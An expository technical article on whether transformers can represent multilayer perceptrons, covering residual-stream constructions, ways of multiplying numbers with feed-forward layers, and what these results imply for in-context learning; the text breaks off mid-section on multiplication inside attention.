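# Can transformers represent multilayer perceptrons, and what does that imply for in-context learning?

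## Transformers, multilayer perceptrons and in-context learning

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and computes a vector of numbers for each item. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call it the standard architecture for building large language models. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a much simpler network that turns one list of numbers into another. Theorists have studied whether a transformer can compute whatever an MLP computes, and whether it can go further and work out, from a few examples in its input, what an unknown MLP would output.

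Interest in whether transformers can represent multilayer perceptrons comes mostly from in-context learning, which is language models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights. One proposed explanation is that the model trains a small network internally, by gradient descent, as it processes the prompt. Much of the theory consists of proofs that transformer weights that can do this exist. Real models get their weights from training, so it is unclear how much these proofs apply to them.

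### Multilayer perceptrons

One layer of an MLP multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a simple nonlinear function r to each coordinate separately:

r(Wx + b)

A common choice for r is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), r(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. An MLP chains several such layers, and the last one often leaves out r so that the output can be negative.

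The standard small example is XOR, the function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. In the lecture notes *Multilayer Perceptrons*, Grosse designs a network for it by hand. One hidden unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output combines them. Grosse uses units that switch abruptly between 0 and 1, but the idea carries over to ReLU. If both rows of W are (1, 1) and b = (0, −1), the hidden units are h₁ = r(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = r(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is y = h₁ − 2h₂.

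| Input x | Wx + b | Hidden units (h₁, h₂) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

ReLU changes a value only in the top row, where −1 becomes 0, but the network fails without it. Without r, the output is 2 − x₁ − x₂, which gives 2 instead of 0 for the input (0, 0). More generally, layers without a nonlinearity between them collapse into one, because W₂(W₁x) is the same as (W₂W₁)x. The same two hidden units can also compute AND and OR if the output weights change from (1, −2), which gives XOR, to (0, 1) for AND or (1, −1) for OR.

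The number of layers in a network is its depth, and the number of units in a layer is that layer's width. Grosse warns that people count depth inconsistently, so a network with one hidden layer may be called a one-, two- or three-layer network, depending on whether they count the input and output layers. This inconsistency can mislead anyone comparing the depths of a transformer and an MLP.

An MLP with a single hidden layer can represent any function of D bits. Grosse's construction works much like a lookup table, with one hidden unit for each of the 2^D possible inputs and an output weight that stores the answer for that input. The number of hidden units therefore grows exponentially with D, but a deeper network can sometimes be much smaller. Grosse's example is parity (whether the number of 1s is odd), which takes exponentially many units in a shallow network but a number proportional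 to D in a deep one. Showing that a network can represent a function is therefore of little use without knowing how large the network must be.

### The transformer block

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. This vector is usually the sum of a vector for the token's content and a vector for its position. A stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, then updates the vectors.

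Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. Write hᵢ for the current vector of token i. Three weight matrices turn it into a query qᵢ = W_Q hᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K hᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V hᵢ. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the key's length d to keep the scores on a steady scale:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

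αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Token i then receives the weighted average of the values, added to what it already had:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Suppose a token's scores against two tokens are 0 and ln 3, about 1.1. Their exponentials are 1 and 3, so the weights are 1/4 and 3/4. If the two values are 10 and 20, attention adds 17.5. Practical models run several of these operations, or heads, in parallel and sum their results. Models that generate text also let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a query at the end of a prompt can draw on everything before it.

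The feed-forward layer then works on each token separately, with the same weights for all of them:

h ← h + W₂ σ(W₁ h)

Here σ is the transformer's own nonlinearity, sometimes ReLU and sometimes a smoother function. The formula omits the biases, but one can recover them by keeping a coordinate of h that always equals 1. Without the first h, the formula is an MLP with one hidden layer, so every transformer block already contains a small MLP. This does not fully answer the question, because the block adds the MLP's output to h instead of passing it on alone, and W₁ and W₂ are the same for every prompt, whereas the MLP we want the transformer to compute or train may have many layers or change from one prompt to the next. We will call this second MLP the emulated network.

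Theoretical papers simplify the block in ways that can affect their results. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step common in practice. They note that layer normalization can drastically change what a transformer can compute, depending on how it is modeled. Some papers replace softmax with "hard" attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token or tokens.

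### The residual stream as shared memory

Both updates add something new to the old vector. This is the residual connection, and the vector it maintains for each token is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a channel that all layers communicate through but that does no processing itself. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix that picks out certain coordinates or combinations of them, and writes to it by adding its result back in.

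If a token's vector is (3, 5, 0) and the third coordinate is free, a feed-forward layer can read the first two coordinates, compute r(5 − 3) = 2 and add (0, 0, 2), which gives (3, 5, 2). Any later layer can then use all three numbers. When the 2 is no longer needed, a later layer can read it and add (0, 0, −2) to free the coordinate again. Information stays until some layer cancels it, which is why Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) similarly describes a "workspace" in which later layers can reach the input and the outputs of all earlier layers.

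The residual stream has limited memory. Elhage and colleagues put it at hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions. A proof that stores an entire emulated network in the stream therefore needs extra width to hold it. This memory is also local to each token, so a number stored in one token's vector can affect another token only through attention.

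### In-context learning

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 3), (2, 5), (4, 9) and then the number 5. Most people would continue with 11, because each second number is twice the first plus one. A model that does the same has learned in context. In general, the prompt contains examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and a query x, and the model has to predict the corresponding y. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) give a language example in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, where the correct continuation of "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" is "dog".

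*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of adaptation that are often both called "learning". Pretraining adjusts the model's weights over a great many sequences. In-context learning happens afterwards, with the weights frozen. Only the vectors in the residual stream differ from one prompt to another, and they are not kept once the prompt is gone.

Garg and colleagues define in-context learning precisely for a class of functions. Each prompt has the form x₁, f(x₁), …, x_k, f(x_k), x, where the function f is drawn at random from the class and the inputs are also drawn at random. A model learns the class in context, up to an error ε, if its average error in predicting f(x) over such prompts is at most ε. Because the average is over a chosen distribution of functions and inputs, a model can meet this definition and still fail on rare functions or on other kinds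 of prompts. The definition also does not depend on where the model's weights came from, so a transformer programmed by hand can satisfy it just as a trained one can.

Number pairs are a long way from ordinary prompts, and researchers chose them for that reason. With French words it is hard to tell whether a model learns the task from the examples or merely recognises a task it met in pretraining. With a freshly drawn function the experimenter knows the right answer and can compare the model with standard methods for fitting data. (Some researchers use "in-context learning" more broadly, for any use of the prompt to improve predictions. The narrower sense, with examples and a query, is the one that matters for MLPs.)

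### Three meanings of "represent"

The sentence "a transformer can represent an MLP" may make any of three claims. Write T for a transformer, and f for an MLP.

- (a) The MLP is built in. For every f there is a choice of transformer weights with which T(x) = f(x) for every input x.
- (b) The MLP's weights arrive in the input. There is one choice of transformer weights with which T(w, x) = f_w(x), where w lists the weights of any MLP up to some size and f_w is the MLP they define.
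- (c) Only examples arrive. There is one choice of transformer weights with which T(x₁, f(x₁), …, x_N, f(x_N), x) is close to f(x), for most f in some class.

*Adaptivity Under Realizability Constraints* (2026) shows that every ReLU MLP can be converted exactly into a transformer of the same depth with one attention head per layer. Such a transformer computes the same function as the MLP, regardless of the examples in its prompt. For instance, a transformer built from an XOR network outputs 0 for (1, 1) even if the prompt opens with ten examples of AND, which would give 1.

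When a network's weights are given in the prompt, one transformer must be able to compute many different networks. For example, it should compute XOR when the prompt contains the output weights (1, −2) and AND when it contains (0, 1). *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves that a single fixed transformer can reproduce any network in a restricted class, given a prompt that encodes that network's weights. The technical difficulty is that the transformer must multiply two parts of its input, the weight and the number it applies to, whereas a feed-forward layer multiplies its input only by constants.

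Another problem is that examples alone may not determine the function, and adding circuitry to the transformer can't fix this. Suppose the prompt gives the value 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), then asks about (1, 1). OR and XOR both fit the examples, but OR gives 1 for (1, 1) and XOR gives 0. The best prediction depends on how likely each function is, which is why the definition by Garg and colleagues includes a distribution over functions. If OR and XOR are equally likely and the penalty is squared error, the best prediction is 1/2, a value that neither function produces.

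Only claim (c) describes in-context learning. A built-in MLP involves no learning from the prompt, and a prompt that spells out the weights leaves nothing to infer. Claim (b) is still relevant because in-context learning can make use of the ability it describes. A transformer that trains an emulated network during its forward pass, the single run from input to output, must hold that network's changing weights in the residual stream and be able to run the network they define. But claim (c) does not require this. As Zhao points out, a transformer can approximate the map from examples to prediction without storing a parameter vector in any readable form, so good predictions for an unknown MLP are not enough to show that the model has an MLP inside it.

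### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

All three claims are about expressivity, the set of functions that a transformer can compute under some setting of its weights. Researchers usually prove such claims by construction, giving an explicit recipe for the weights. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects dozens of pages of these recipes and describes the approach as programming algorithms into a transformer's parameters.

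In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) distinguish expressivity, which is whether some transformer can solve a task, from learnability, which is whether training on finite data will find such a transformer. Zhao calls an expressivity theorem "a possibility result, not a training guarantee". Most existing theory concerns expressivity, and in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) say that little work addresses how training could arrive at the solutions.

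Training cannot always find the weights for a function that a neural network can represent. Grosse's original XOR network, with its abrupt on-off units, works perfectly once somebody sets the weights by hand. But gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot learn the weights of such units. It nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and for an on-off unit a tiny nudge almost always changes nothing, so there is no direction to follow. Replacing the abrupt switch with a gradual one lets small nudges change the error, which makes the network much easier to train with almost no loss in what it can represent.

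A proof that transformers cannot represent a function supports safer conclusions about trained models than a proof that they can. If no weights for a transformer of a given size compute the function, training a transformer of that size will not produce such weights, provided the proof's idealised transformer matches the real one closely enough. If some weights do compute it, training may still miss them, or it may find quite different weights that give the same answers by another method.

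## Building a fixed multilayer perceptron into a transformer of the same depth

It is easy to prove that for any given MLP, some transformer computes the same function. A block's feed-forward layer can compute one layer of the MLP if nothing else in the block changes the result. But attention mixes in other tokens, and the residual connection keeps the old vector, which an MLP would discard.

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression*, write out the argument in full. Their MLP has L hidden layers of W units each. It starts from h₀ = x, computes

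hₗ₊₁ = r(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

L times, and outputs A_L h_L + b_L. Their transformer has L blocks, one for each hidden layer.

Setting the value matrix W_V to zero switches off attention. Every value vⱼ is then zero, so the attention layer adds nothing and the residual connection carries h through unchanged. Jiao and colleagues instead zero the matrix that maps a head's output back into the residual stream, which has the same effect. The blocks now process each token separately, so a single token's vector must contain the whole input x.

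### Keeping or erasing the old vector

With attention off, a block computes h + W₂ r(W₁h + b). Setting W₁ = A and W₂ to the identity matrix gives h + r(Ah + b), which is the MLP layer's output plus an unwanted copy of h. For example, if h = 5 and the MLP layer is r(2h − 7), the layer's output is 3, but the block passes 5 + 3 = 8 to the next block.

One remedy is never to write over anything. The token's vector starts with spare coordinates set to zero, and W₂ sends the new layer there:

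(x, 0) → (x, r(Ax + b))

In the example, (5, 0) becomes (5, 3). The next block gives zero weight to the 5, uses only the 3, and writes its result into further spare coordinates. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, use a variant in which a learned matrix multiplies the old vector before the addition. This lets them discard x afterwards, but requires three transformer layers per MLP layer: one to add the spare coordinates, one to compute and one to discard x. An ordinary transformer can keep x in place, which uses more memory but avoids the extra layers.

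The alternative is to erase the old vector, using the identity

x = r(x) − r(−x)

For x = 5 the right-hand side is 5 − 0, and for x = −5 it is 0 − 5. Two hidden units can therefore reproduce any coordinate, positive or negative, and the layer can subtract the result. Jiao and colleagues give each feed-forward layer 3W hidden units, which compute r(Ah + b), r(h) and r(−h), and combine them so that h cancels exactly:

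h + r(Ah + b) − r(h) + r(−h) = r(Ah + b)

In the last block, W₂ also applies the output matrix A_L to the new layer, so the final linear step doesn't need a separate block.

After the first block, half of the erasing units do nothing. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so r(h) is just h and r(−h) is zero. One unit per coordinate is then enough:

h + r(Ah + b) − r(h) = r(Ah + b)

Takeshita and Imaizumi (2025), in *Approximation of Permutation Invariant Polynomials by Transformers*, state a similar result for ReLU networks whose inputs, hidden values and outputs are all non-negative. Such a network of width N fits into a transformer of the same depth and width 2N. They use "width" to mean the number of coordinates in a token's vector, so the factor of two does not count hidden units.

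The costs for an MLP with d inputs and m outputs, neither larger than W, are as follows.

| Treatment of the old vector | Coordinates per token | Hidden units per feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it and write into spare coordinates | d + (L − 1)W + m | W |
| Erase it with two units per coordinate | W | at most 3W |
| Erase it with one unit per coordinate (non-negative entries only) | W | at most 2W |

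For ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, keeping everything takes 9,020 coordinates per token. Erasing takes 1,000 coordinates and up to 3,000 hidden units, which is much closer to the typical transformer ratio of four hidden units per coordinate. The erasing units also add few weights. Apart from the W² entries of A, a middle layer with two erasers per coordinate has only 5W nonzero weights, all 1 or −1.

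### XOR, block by block

The XOR network from the previous section computes

y = r(x₁ + x₂) − 2r(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network has one hidden layer, so one transformer block is enough. The residual stream starts as (x₁, x₂, 0). The two hidden units compute the two ReLU terms, and W₂ adds them to the third coordinate with weights 1 and −2. For the input (1, 0), the units are 1 and 0, and the stream ends as (1, 0, 1). For (1, 1), they are 2 and 1, which contribute 2 − 2 = 0, so the stream stays at (1, 1, 0).

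Spreading the computation over two blocks, with only two coordinates to work in, shows the erasing at work. Block 1 has to replace (x₁, x₂) with the hidden values h₁ = r(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = r(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Bits are never negative, so one erasing unit per coordinate will do:

- first coordinate: x₁ + r(x₁ + x₂) − r(x₁) = h₁
- second coordinate: x₂ + r(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − r(x₂) = h₂

Block 2 has to turn (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ − 2h₂, 0). The residual connection already keeps h₁, so the block doesn't have to erase both numbers and write the answer afresh, as the general recipe would. It can instead use a single hidden unit, r(h₂), and add it to the first coordinate with weight −2 and to the second with weight −1.

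| Input | Stream after block 1 | r(h₂) in block 2 | Stream after block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) |

The first coordinate now holds the XOR of the inputs. If x₁ were −3, the single eraser r(x₁) would be 0, and the −3 would remain in the input to block 2. This is why the general construction needs both r(x) and r(−x).

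### Letting attention carry the weights

Attention can also compute the matrix product Ah, and *Adaptivity Under Realizability Constraints* uses this to prove its equal-depth result. If the sequence has only one token, its softmax weight is exp(s)/exp(s) = 1 whatever the score s is, so the query and key matrices can be zero. Attention then returns the token's value, W_V h, which equals Ah when W_V = A. Adding a bias and applying a ReLU completes the MLP layer.

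The proof uses no erasing units because its transformer has a different kind of block, with no residual connection and no separate feed-forward layer. Each layer consists of attention followed by a bias and a ReLU. The proof also depends on having a single token. With zero queries and keys, attention would weight several tokens equally, and each would receive the average of their values. For example, if two tokens in the XOR network hold (0, 0) and (1, 1), both are treated as (½, ½), and the network outputs 1 for each instead of the correct 0.

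### Attention as a maximum

Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, use attention in a way that requires several tokens. Each unit in a maxout network computes several linear functions of its input, with biases, and outputs the largest value. The number of functions is the unit's rank. ReLU is a special case of rank 2, since r(z) is the larger of 0 and z.

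If each candidate number sits in its own token and serves as both score and value, hard attention returns the maximum, because only the highest score gets any weight. Softmax attention comes close when the scores are multiplied by a large factor λ. With candidates 0 and 2, the weighted average is 1.76 for λ = 1 and 1.9999 for λ = 5.

Gu and colleagues use three blocks for each maxout layer. A feed-forward layer computes what each token contributes to the linear functions, an attention layer sums the contributions, and another attention layer takes the maxima. The feed-forward layer has the same weights for every token, but a linear function of the whole sequence usually weights the tokens differently. They therefore shift each token's numbers into a separate range, so that one piecewise linear function can weight each token differently.

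A transformer can emulate a maxout network with D layers using 3D blocks, as long as the network's rank is no larger than the number of tokens. A ReLU network with D hidden layers takes 3D + 1. With hard attention, the transformer matches the network exactly on a bounded set of inputs, and with softmax attention it can get as close as desired. The transformer is about three times as deep as the MLP, but the emulated network can take the whole sequence as its input, whereas the feed-forward construction handles one token at a time. The attention construction also needs many heads. For a ReLU network with 1,000 units per layer, spread over 10 tokens, the formula gives 2,200 per block. Most of their weights are zero, and Gu and colleagues find that the number of nonzero weights grows at the same rate as in the maxout network.

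The example with candidates 0 and 2 also shows how a single attention head can act as an MLP neuron. Let z = w·x + b be the neuron's input. The token attends to itself, with score z and value z, and to a constant token with score 0 and value 0. It receives

z · exp(z) / (1 + exp(z))

This is the SiLU function, a smooth approximation of ReLU, and multiplying the scores by a large enough λ brings it as close to ReLU as desired. In principle, a transformer could therefore do without feed-forward layers, but it would need an entire attention head for each neuron and a mask that hides all the other tokens. Gu and colleagues leave open whether attention alone can emulate feed-forward networks efficiently.

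### Layer normalization and the residual coefficient

All of these constructions leave out layer normalization. Takeshita and Imaizumi say, without giving an argument, that this does not affect what a transformer can express, but Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that it can matter a great deal.

Adding layer normalization requires at least a change of weights. Layer normalization subtracts a vector's mean from each entry and divides by the standard deviation. Between the two XOR blocks, the stream is (1, 0) for inputs whose XOR is 1, and (2, 1) for the input (1, 1), whose XOR is 0. Both vectors normalize to (1, −1), so block 2 would produce the same output for both. One workaround is to store each number alongside its negative, which makes the mean zero, and to add two large constants, C and −C. The constants dominate the standard deviation, so every vector is divided by nearly the same amount,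 and later weights can undo the division. For bounded inputs, this recovers the MLP approximately, but no longer exactly.

The residual connection is easier to deal with. Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua (2025), in *Exact Sequence Interpolation with Transformers*, multiply the old vector by an adjustable number η:

h ← ηh + W₂ r(W₁h + b)

With η = 1 this is the usual residual connection, and with η = 0 it is a plain MLP layer that needs no erasing units. Alcalde and colleagues call the adjustable η crucial to their main result. They show that, under mild conditions, transformers with feed-forward layers at most four units wide can exactly fit any finite set of input and output sequences. If η were fixed at 1, erasing a vector of just two coordinates could use all four units.

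Yu and colleagues allow more freedom by replacing η with a matrix. They prove that returning to the ordinary residual connection at most doubles the width and quadruples the depth. A fixed residual connection can therefore make the transformer larger by a constant factor, but it does not limit which functions transformers can compute.

### What carries over from MLPs

Transformers can therefore represent anything MLPs can, with only a constant-factor increase in size. This is mainly useful to theorists, who can turn a theorem about what MLPs can approximate into one about transformers. Kratsios, Limmer and colleagues (2026) do this in *AFNO* for a model that predicts the prices of stock options. They derive their results for ReLU MLPs, which are easier to analyse, and then use the one-token construction to convert the MLPs into transformers.

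Theorems about what MLPs of a given size cannot do don't carry over to transformers through this conversion, because a transformer might be able to do more. *Adaptivity Under Realizability Constraints* notes that its upper bounds on error carry over directly, but its proofs that one kind of learner outperforms another need a separate argument.

None of this helps explain in-context learning, and the version without attention rules it out. Alcalde and colleagues point out that, without attention, two sequences that differ only in their last token must produce identical outputs at every other token. The prediction at the query therefore cannot depend on the examples. Attention lets the tokens interact, but the emulated network's weights are still fixed in advance. If the prompt supplied the matrix A instead, the blocks would have to multiply numbers in the residual stream by one another.

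## Multiplying two numbers with a feed-forward layer

If an emulated network's weights arrive in the prompt, the transformer has to compute Wx with both W and x in the residual stream. Each entry is a sum of products:

(Wx)ᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₖxₖ

A feed-forward layer cannot directly multiply two numbers in the residual stream by each other, because it only multiplies them by fixed weights.

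A ReLU network can only approximate multiplication, because its output is a piecewise linear function of its input and the product xy is not. Along the line x = y = t, for example, xy equals t², which is curved everywhere. The number of units and layers needed depends on the desired accuracy.

The usual first step is to turn multiplication into squaring. Since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y²,

xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²)

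For 3 and 4, this gives ½(49 − 9 − 16) = 12. The matrix W₁ can form x + y, and W₂ can do the subtraction and halving, so the nonlinear part only has to square single numbers. A variant uses two squares instead of three:

xy = ¼((x + y)² − (x − y)²)

### Three GeLU units

Many transformers replace ReLU with the Gaussian error linear unit, GeLU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its graph is close to ReLU's except near zero, where it bends smoothly. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2023) uses this bend to multiply two numbers.

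The Taylor series around zero is

GeLU(x) = x/2 + x²/√(2π) − x⁴/(6√(2π)) + …

In the combination GeLU(x + y) − GeLU(x) − GeLU(y), the linear terms cancel and the squared terms leave 2xy/√(2π), which equals √(2/π)·xy. Multiplying by √(π/2) gives

xy ≈ √(π/2)(GeLU(x + y) − GeLU(x) − GeLU(y))

For x = y = 0.1, GeLU(0.2) is 0.115852 and GeLU(0.1) is 0.053983, so the formula gives 0.00988 instead of 0.01. The error comes mostly from the x⁴ term and is about xy(2x² + 3xy + 2y²)/6, or 1.2% of the product here. (Akyürek and colleagues give the error as third order, but GeLU has no cubic term, so it is fourth order. Their printed series also doubles the coefficient of x², though their final formula is right.)

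The formula fails badly for larger inputs. It gives 0.34 for 1 × 1 and 0.01 for 3 × 3, because GeLU is almost straight out there and the three terms nearly cancel. The remedy is to divide both inputs by a large number N and multiply the result by N², which makes the relative error N² times smaller. In exact arithmetic, N can be as large as we like. On a real computer it can't, as the product 1 × 1 shows if the machine rounds each GeLU value to four significant digits:

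| N | Result in exact arithmetic | Result with four-digit GeLU values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 1.003 |
| 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.504 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 | 0 |

As N grows, the GeLU values shrink like 1/N, but the small difference that carries the product shrinks like 1/N², so rounding eventually erases it. The final factor of N² also magnifies the rounding error. The approximation error falls like 1/N² while the rounding error grows like N, so the best N balances the two. Akyürek and colleagues briefly acknowledge this limit when they write that their operations are as precise as desired "or allowed by system precision".

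Other smooth functions work too. If f″(c) is nonzero at some point c, then f(c + x + y) − f(c + x) − f(c + y) + f(c) is approximately f″(c)xy for small x and y. Akyürek and colleagues expand only around zero, where tanh has no squared term, so they need six tanh units. Four are enough around a point where the second derivative of tanh is nonzero. ReLU has no such point, since it is linear on both sides of its corner.

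### Four operations for writing algorithms

Akyürek and colleagues use the gadget to build a small instruction set. They show that one transformer layer can carry out any of four operations:

- **mov** copies numbers from one token's vector to another's, using attention.
- **mul** multiplies two matrices that sit in the same token's vector, using the GeLU gadget for each product of entries.
- **div** divides numbers by the absolute value of another number in the same vector.
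- **aff** multiplies numbers by fixed weights, adds constants and writes down the result.

To avoid the bend in GeLU, aff adds a large constant N, which moves the input to where GeLU is almost straight, so GeLU(N + x) − N ≈ x. The div operation uses layer normalization. In the previous section, two large constants C and −C kept the standard deviation nearly fixed. If the entries are instead Nc and −Nc, where c is the divisor, normalization divides the other entries by a standard deviation nearly proportional to |c|.

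Nine of these operations carry out one step of gradient descent on a linear model w·x and then predict the next output. The first prediction, w·x₁, needs only aff, because the starting value of w is built into the transformer. The first mul multiplies the prediction error by x₁ to get the gradient. The second multiplies the updated w by the next input, x₂, because the updated w depends on the prompt and can't be stored as a fixed weight.

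### Squaring with one ReLU layer

A ReLU layer can approximate x² by a chain of straight segments. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal pieces and join the points of the curve at the breakpoints. The first segment has slope 1/n, and each later one is steeper by 2/n. One ReLU unit can produce each change of slope:

x² ≈ (1/n)r(x) + (2/n)[r(x − 1/n) + r(x − 2/n) + … + r(x − (n − 1)/n)]

With n = 2 this is ½r(x) + r(x − ½), which is exact at 0, ½ and 1. Between neighbouring breakpoints a and a + h, the segment lies above the curve by (x − a)(a + h − x), which is largest halfway, at h²/4. Since h = 1/n, the error is at most 1/(4n²), so 500 units keep it within one millionth.

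No other choice of weights does much better. A layer with n units produces at most n + 1 segments, and the best straight-line approximation to x² over an interval of length h has a maximum error of h²/8.

*Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies this way inside an ordinary transformer block, using the two-square identity with n units for (x + y)² and n for (x − y)². If x and y lie between −1 and 1, the numbers to square lie between −2 and 2, and the product has an error of at most 1/n². With n = 4, for example, the breakpoints are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. For ¼ × ¼, the layer approximates (½)² as ½ and gets 0² right, so it returns ⅛ instead of 1/16. The error is 1/16, the largest the bound allows.

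### Squaring by folding

Depth makes squaring much cheaper. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, builds the same chain of segments from a function that folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half:

g(x) = 2x for x < ½, and 2(1 − x) for x ≥ ½

The graph of g is a single tooth, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0. Applying g twice gives two teeth, three times gives four, and s times gives a sawtooth gₛ with 2ˢ⁻¹ teeth. The sawtooth comes from earlier work by Telgarsky, and Yarotsky observed that it is exactly what one needs to refine an approximation of x².

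Start with a single segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which approximates x² by x. Its largest error is ¼, at the midpoint. Splitting it in two lowers the midpoint by ¼ and leaves the ends in place, so the correction is one tooth of height ¼. The next split halves both segments, and the correction is two teeth of height 1/16. After m splits, the approximation is

fₘ(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/4² − … − gₘ(x)/4ᵐ

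with an error of at most 1/4ᵐ⁺¹. For x = 0.3, where the correct square is 0.09, it goes as follows.

| Splits m | Tooth value gₘ(0.3) | Approximation fₘ(0.3) | Error | Largest error for any x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.09375 | 0.00375 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.090625 | 0.000625 | 0.00098 |

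The residual stream suits this method well, because one coordinate can hold the latest tooth value g and another the running total t. Both start at x, and block s then updates them with just two hidden units, r(g) and r(g − ½):

g ← g + r(g) − 4r(g − ½)

t ← t − (2r(g) − 4r(g − ½))/4ˢ

Nine such blocks bring the error below one in a million, with 18 hidden units in total instead of 500. Rounding has little effect because, although each fold doubles any error in g, the formula divides the result by a number four times as large as the previous one.

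This reduction in units requires depth that grows with the accuracy. Yarotsky proves that with a fixed number H of hidden layers, the number of units needed for an error ε must grow at least roughly like (1/ε)^(1/(2H)), for x² and every other smooth function that isn't a straight line. With the sawtooth, both the depth and the total number of units grow only like log(1/ε).

To multiply numbers between −M and M, Yarotsky first scales them to fit the interval from 0 to 1. If s is the approximate squaring function, then

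xy ≈ 2M²(s(|x + y|/2M) − s(|x|/2M) − s(|y|/2M))

(The paper mistakenly prints the factor as M²/8, but this does not affect the theorem.) The result is exactly zero whenever x or y is zero, so the zero weights in a sparse emulated network add no error.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1, and the product must be accurate to one in a million. The table below uses the two-square identity for both ReLU methods.

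| Method | Feed-forward layers | Hidden units per layer | Cost of doubling the range of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU gadget, with N about 1,100 | 1 | 3 | N four times as large |
| One ReLU layer | 1 | 2,000 | Twice as many units |
| Sawtooth | 10 | 4 | One more layer |

With N this large, the GeLU gadget needs about nine significant digits. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven, so the gadget would miss the accuracy target, even though it appears to need by far the fewest resources. One of the sawtooth's ten layers computes absolute values, and the other nine fold. Each layer needs its own block in a standard transformer, because a feed-forward layer has only one hidden layer.

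*Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) gives an intermediate design that computes products with ReLU networks of adjustable width. For inputs between −C and C, a network with depth L and width 9N + 1 has an error of at most 24C²/Nᴸ, where N is now a whole number that sets the width. For C = 1 and N = 10, eight layers of 91 units meet the target.

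*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) proves that a ReLU network of width 7 and depth D ≥ 5 can multiply two numbers between −c and c, for any c ≥ 1, with an error of at most c²·2⁶⁻ᴰ. At depth 5 this bound is 2c², twice the largest possible product, but each further layer halves it, and at depth 26 it is below a millionth of c². Six of the units multiply the inputs after rescaling them to between 0 and 1. The seventh carries the sum of the rescaled inputs to the end, where the network uses it to undo the rescaling. In a transformer, the residual stream could carry that sum instead.

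### The products already inside attention

Attention multiplies activations without any gadget. Its query-key scores are already sums of products of numbers from the residual stream, and they are exact. Ben-Shaul, Galanti and Dekel (2023), in *Exploring the Approximation Capabilities of Multiplicative Neural Networks for Smooth Functions*, count self-attention among the architectures with built-in multiplication. They show that such multiplications can save layers. For functions made up of a limited range of frequencies, their multiplicative networks need a depth of order log(1/ε), while the best ReLU construction they cite needs the square of that. (This compares two constructions, and a better ReLU network might exist.)

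The difficulty is getting the product out, because softmax turns the scores into weights before anything reaches the residual stream. The two-token arrangement from the previous section offers one way around this. Let a token attend to itself with score xy and value 1, and to a constant token with score 0 and value 0. It receives

exp(xy) / (1 + exp(xy)) ≈ ½ + xy/4

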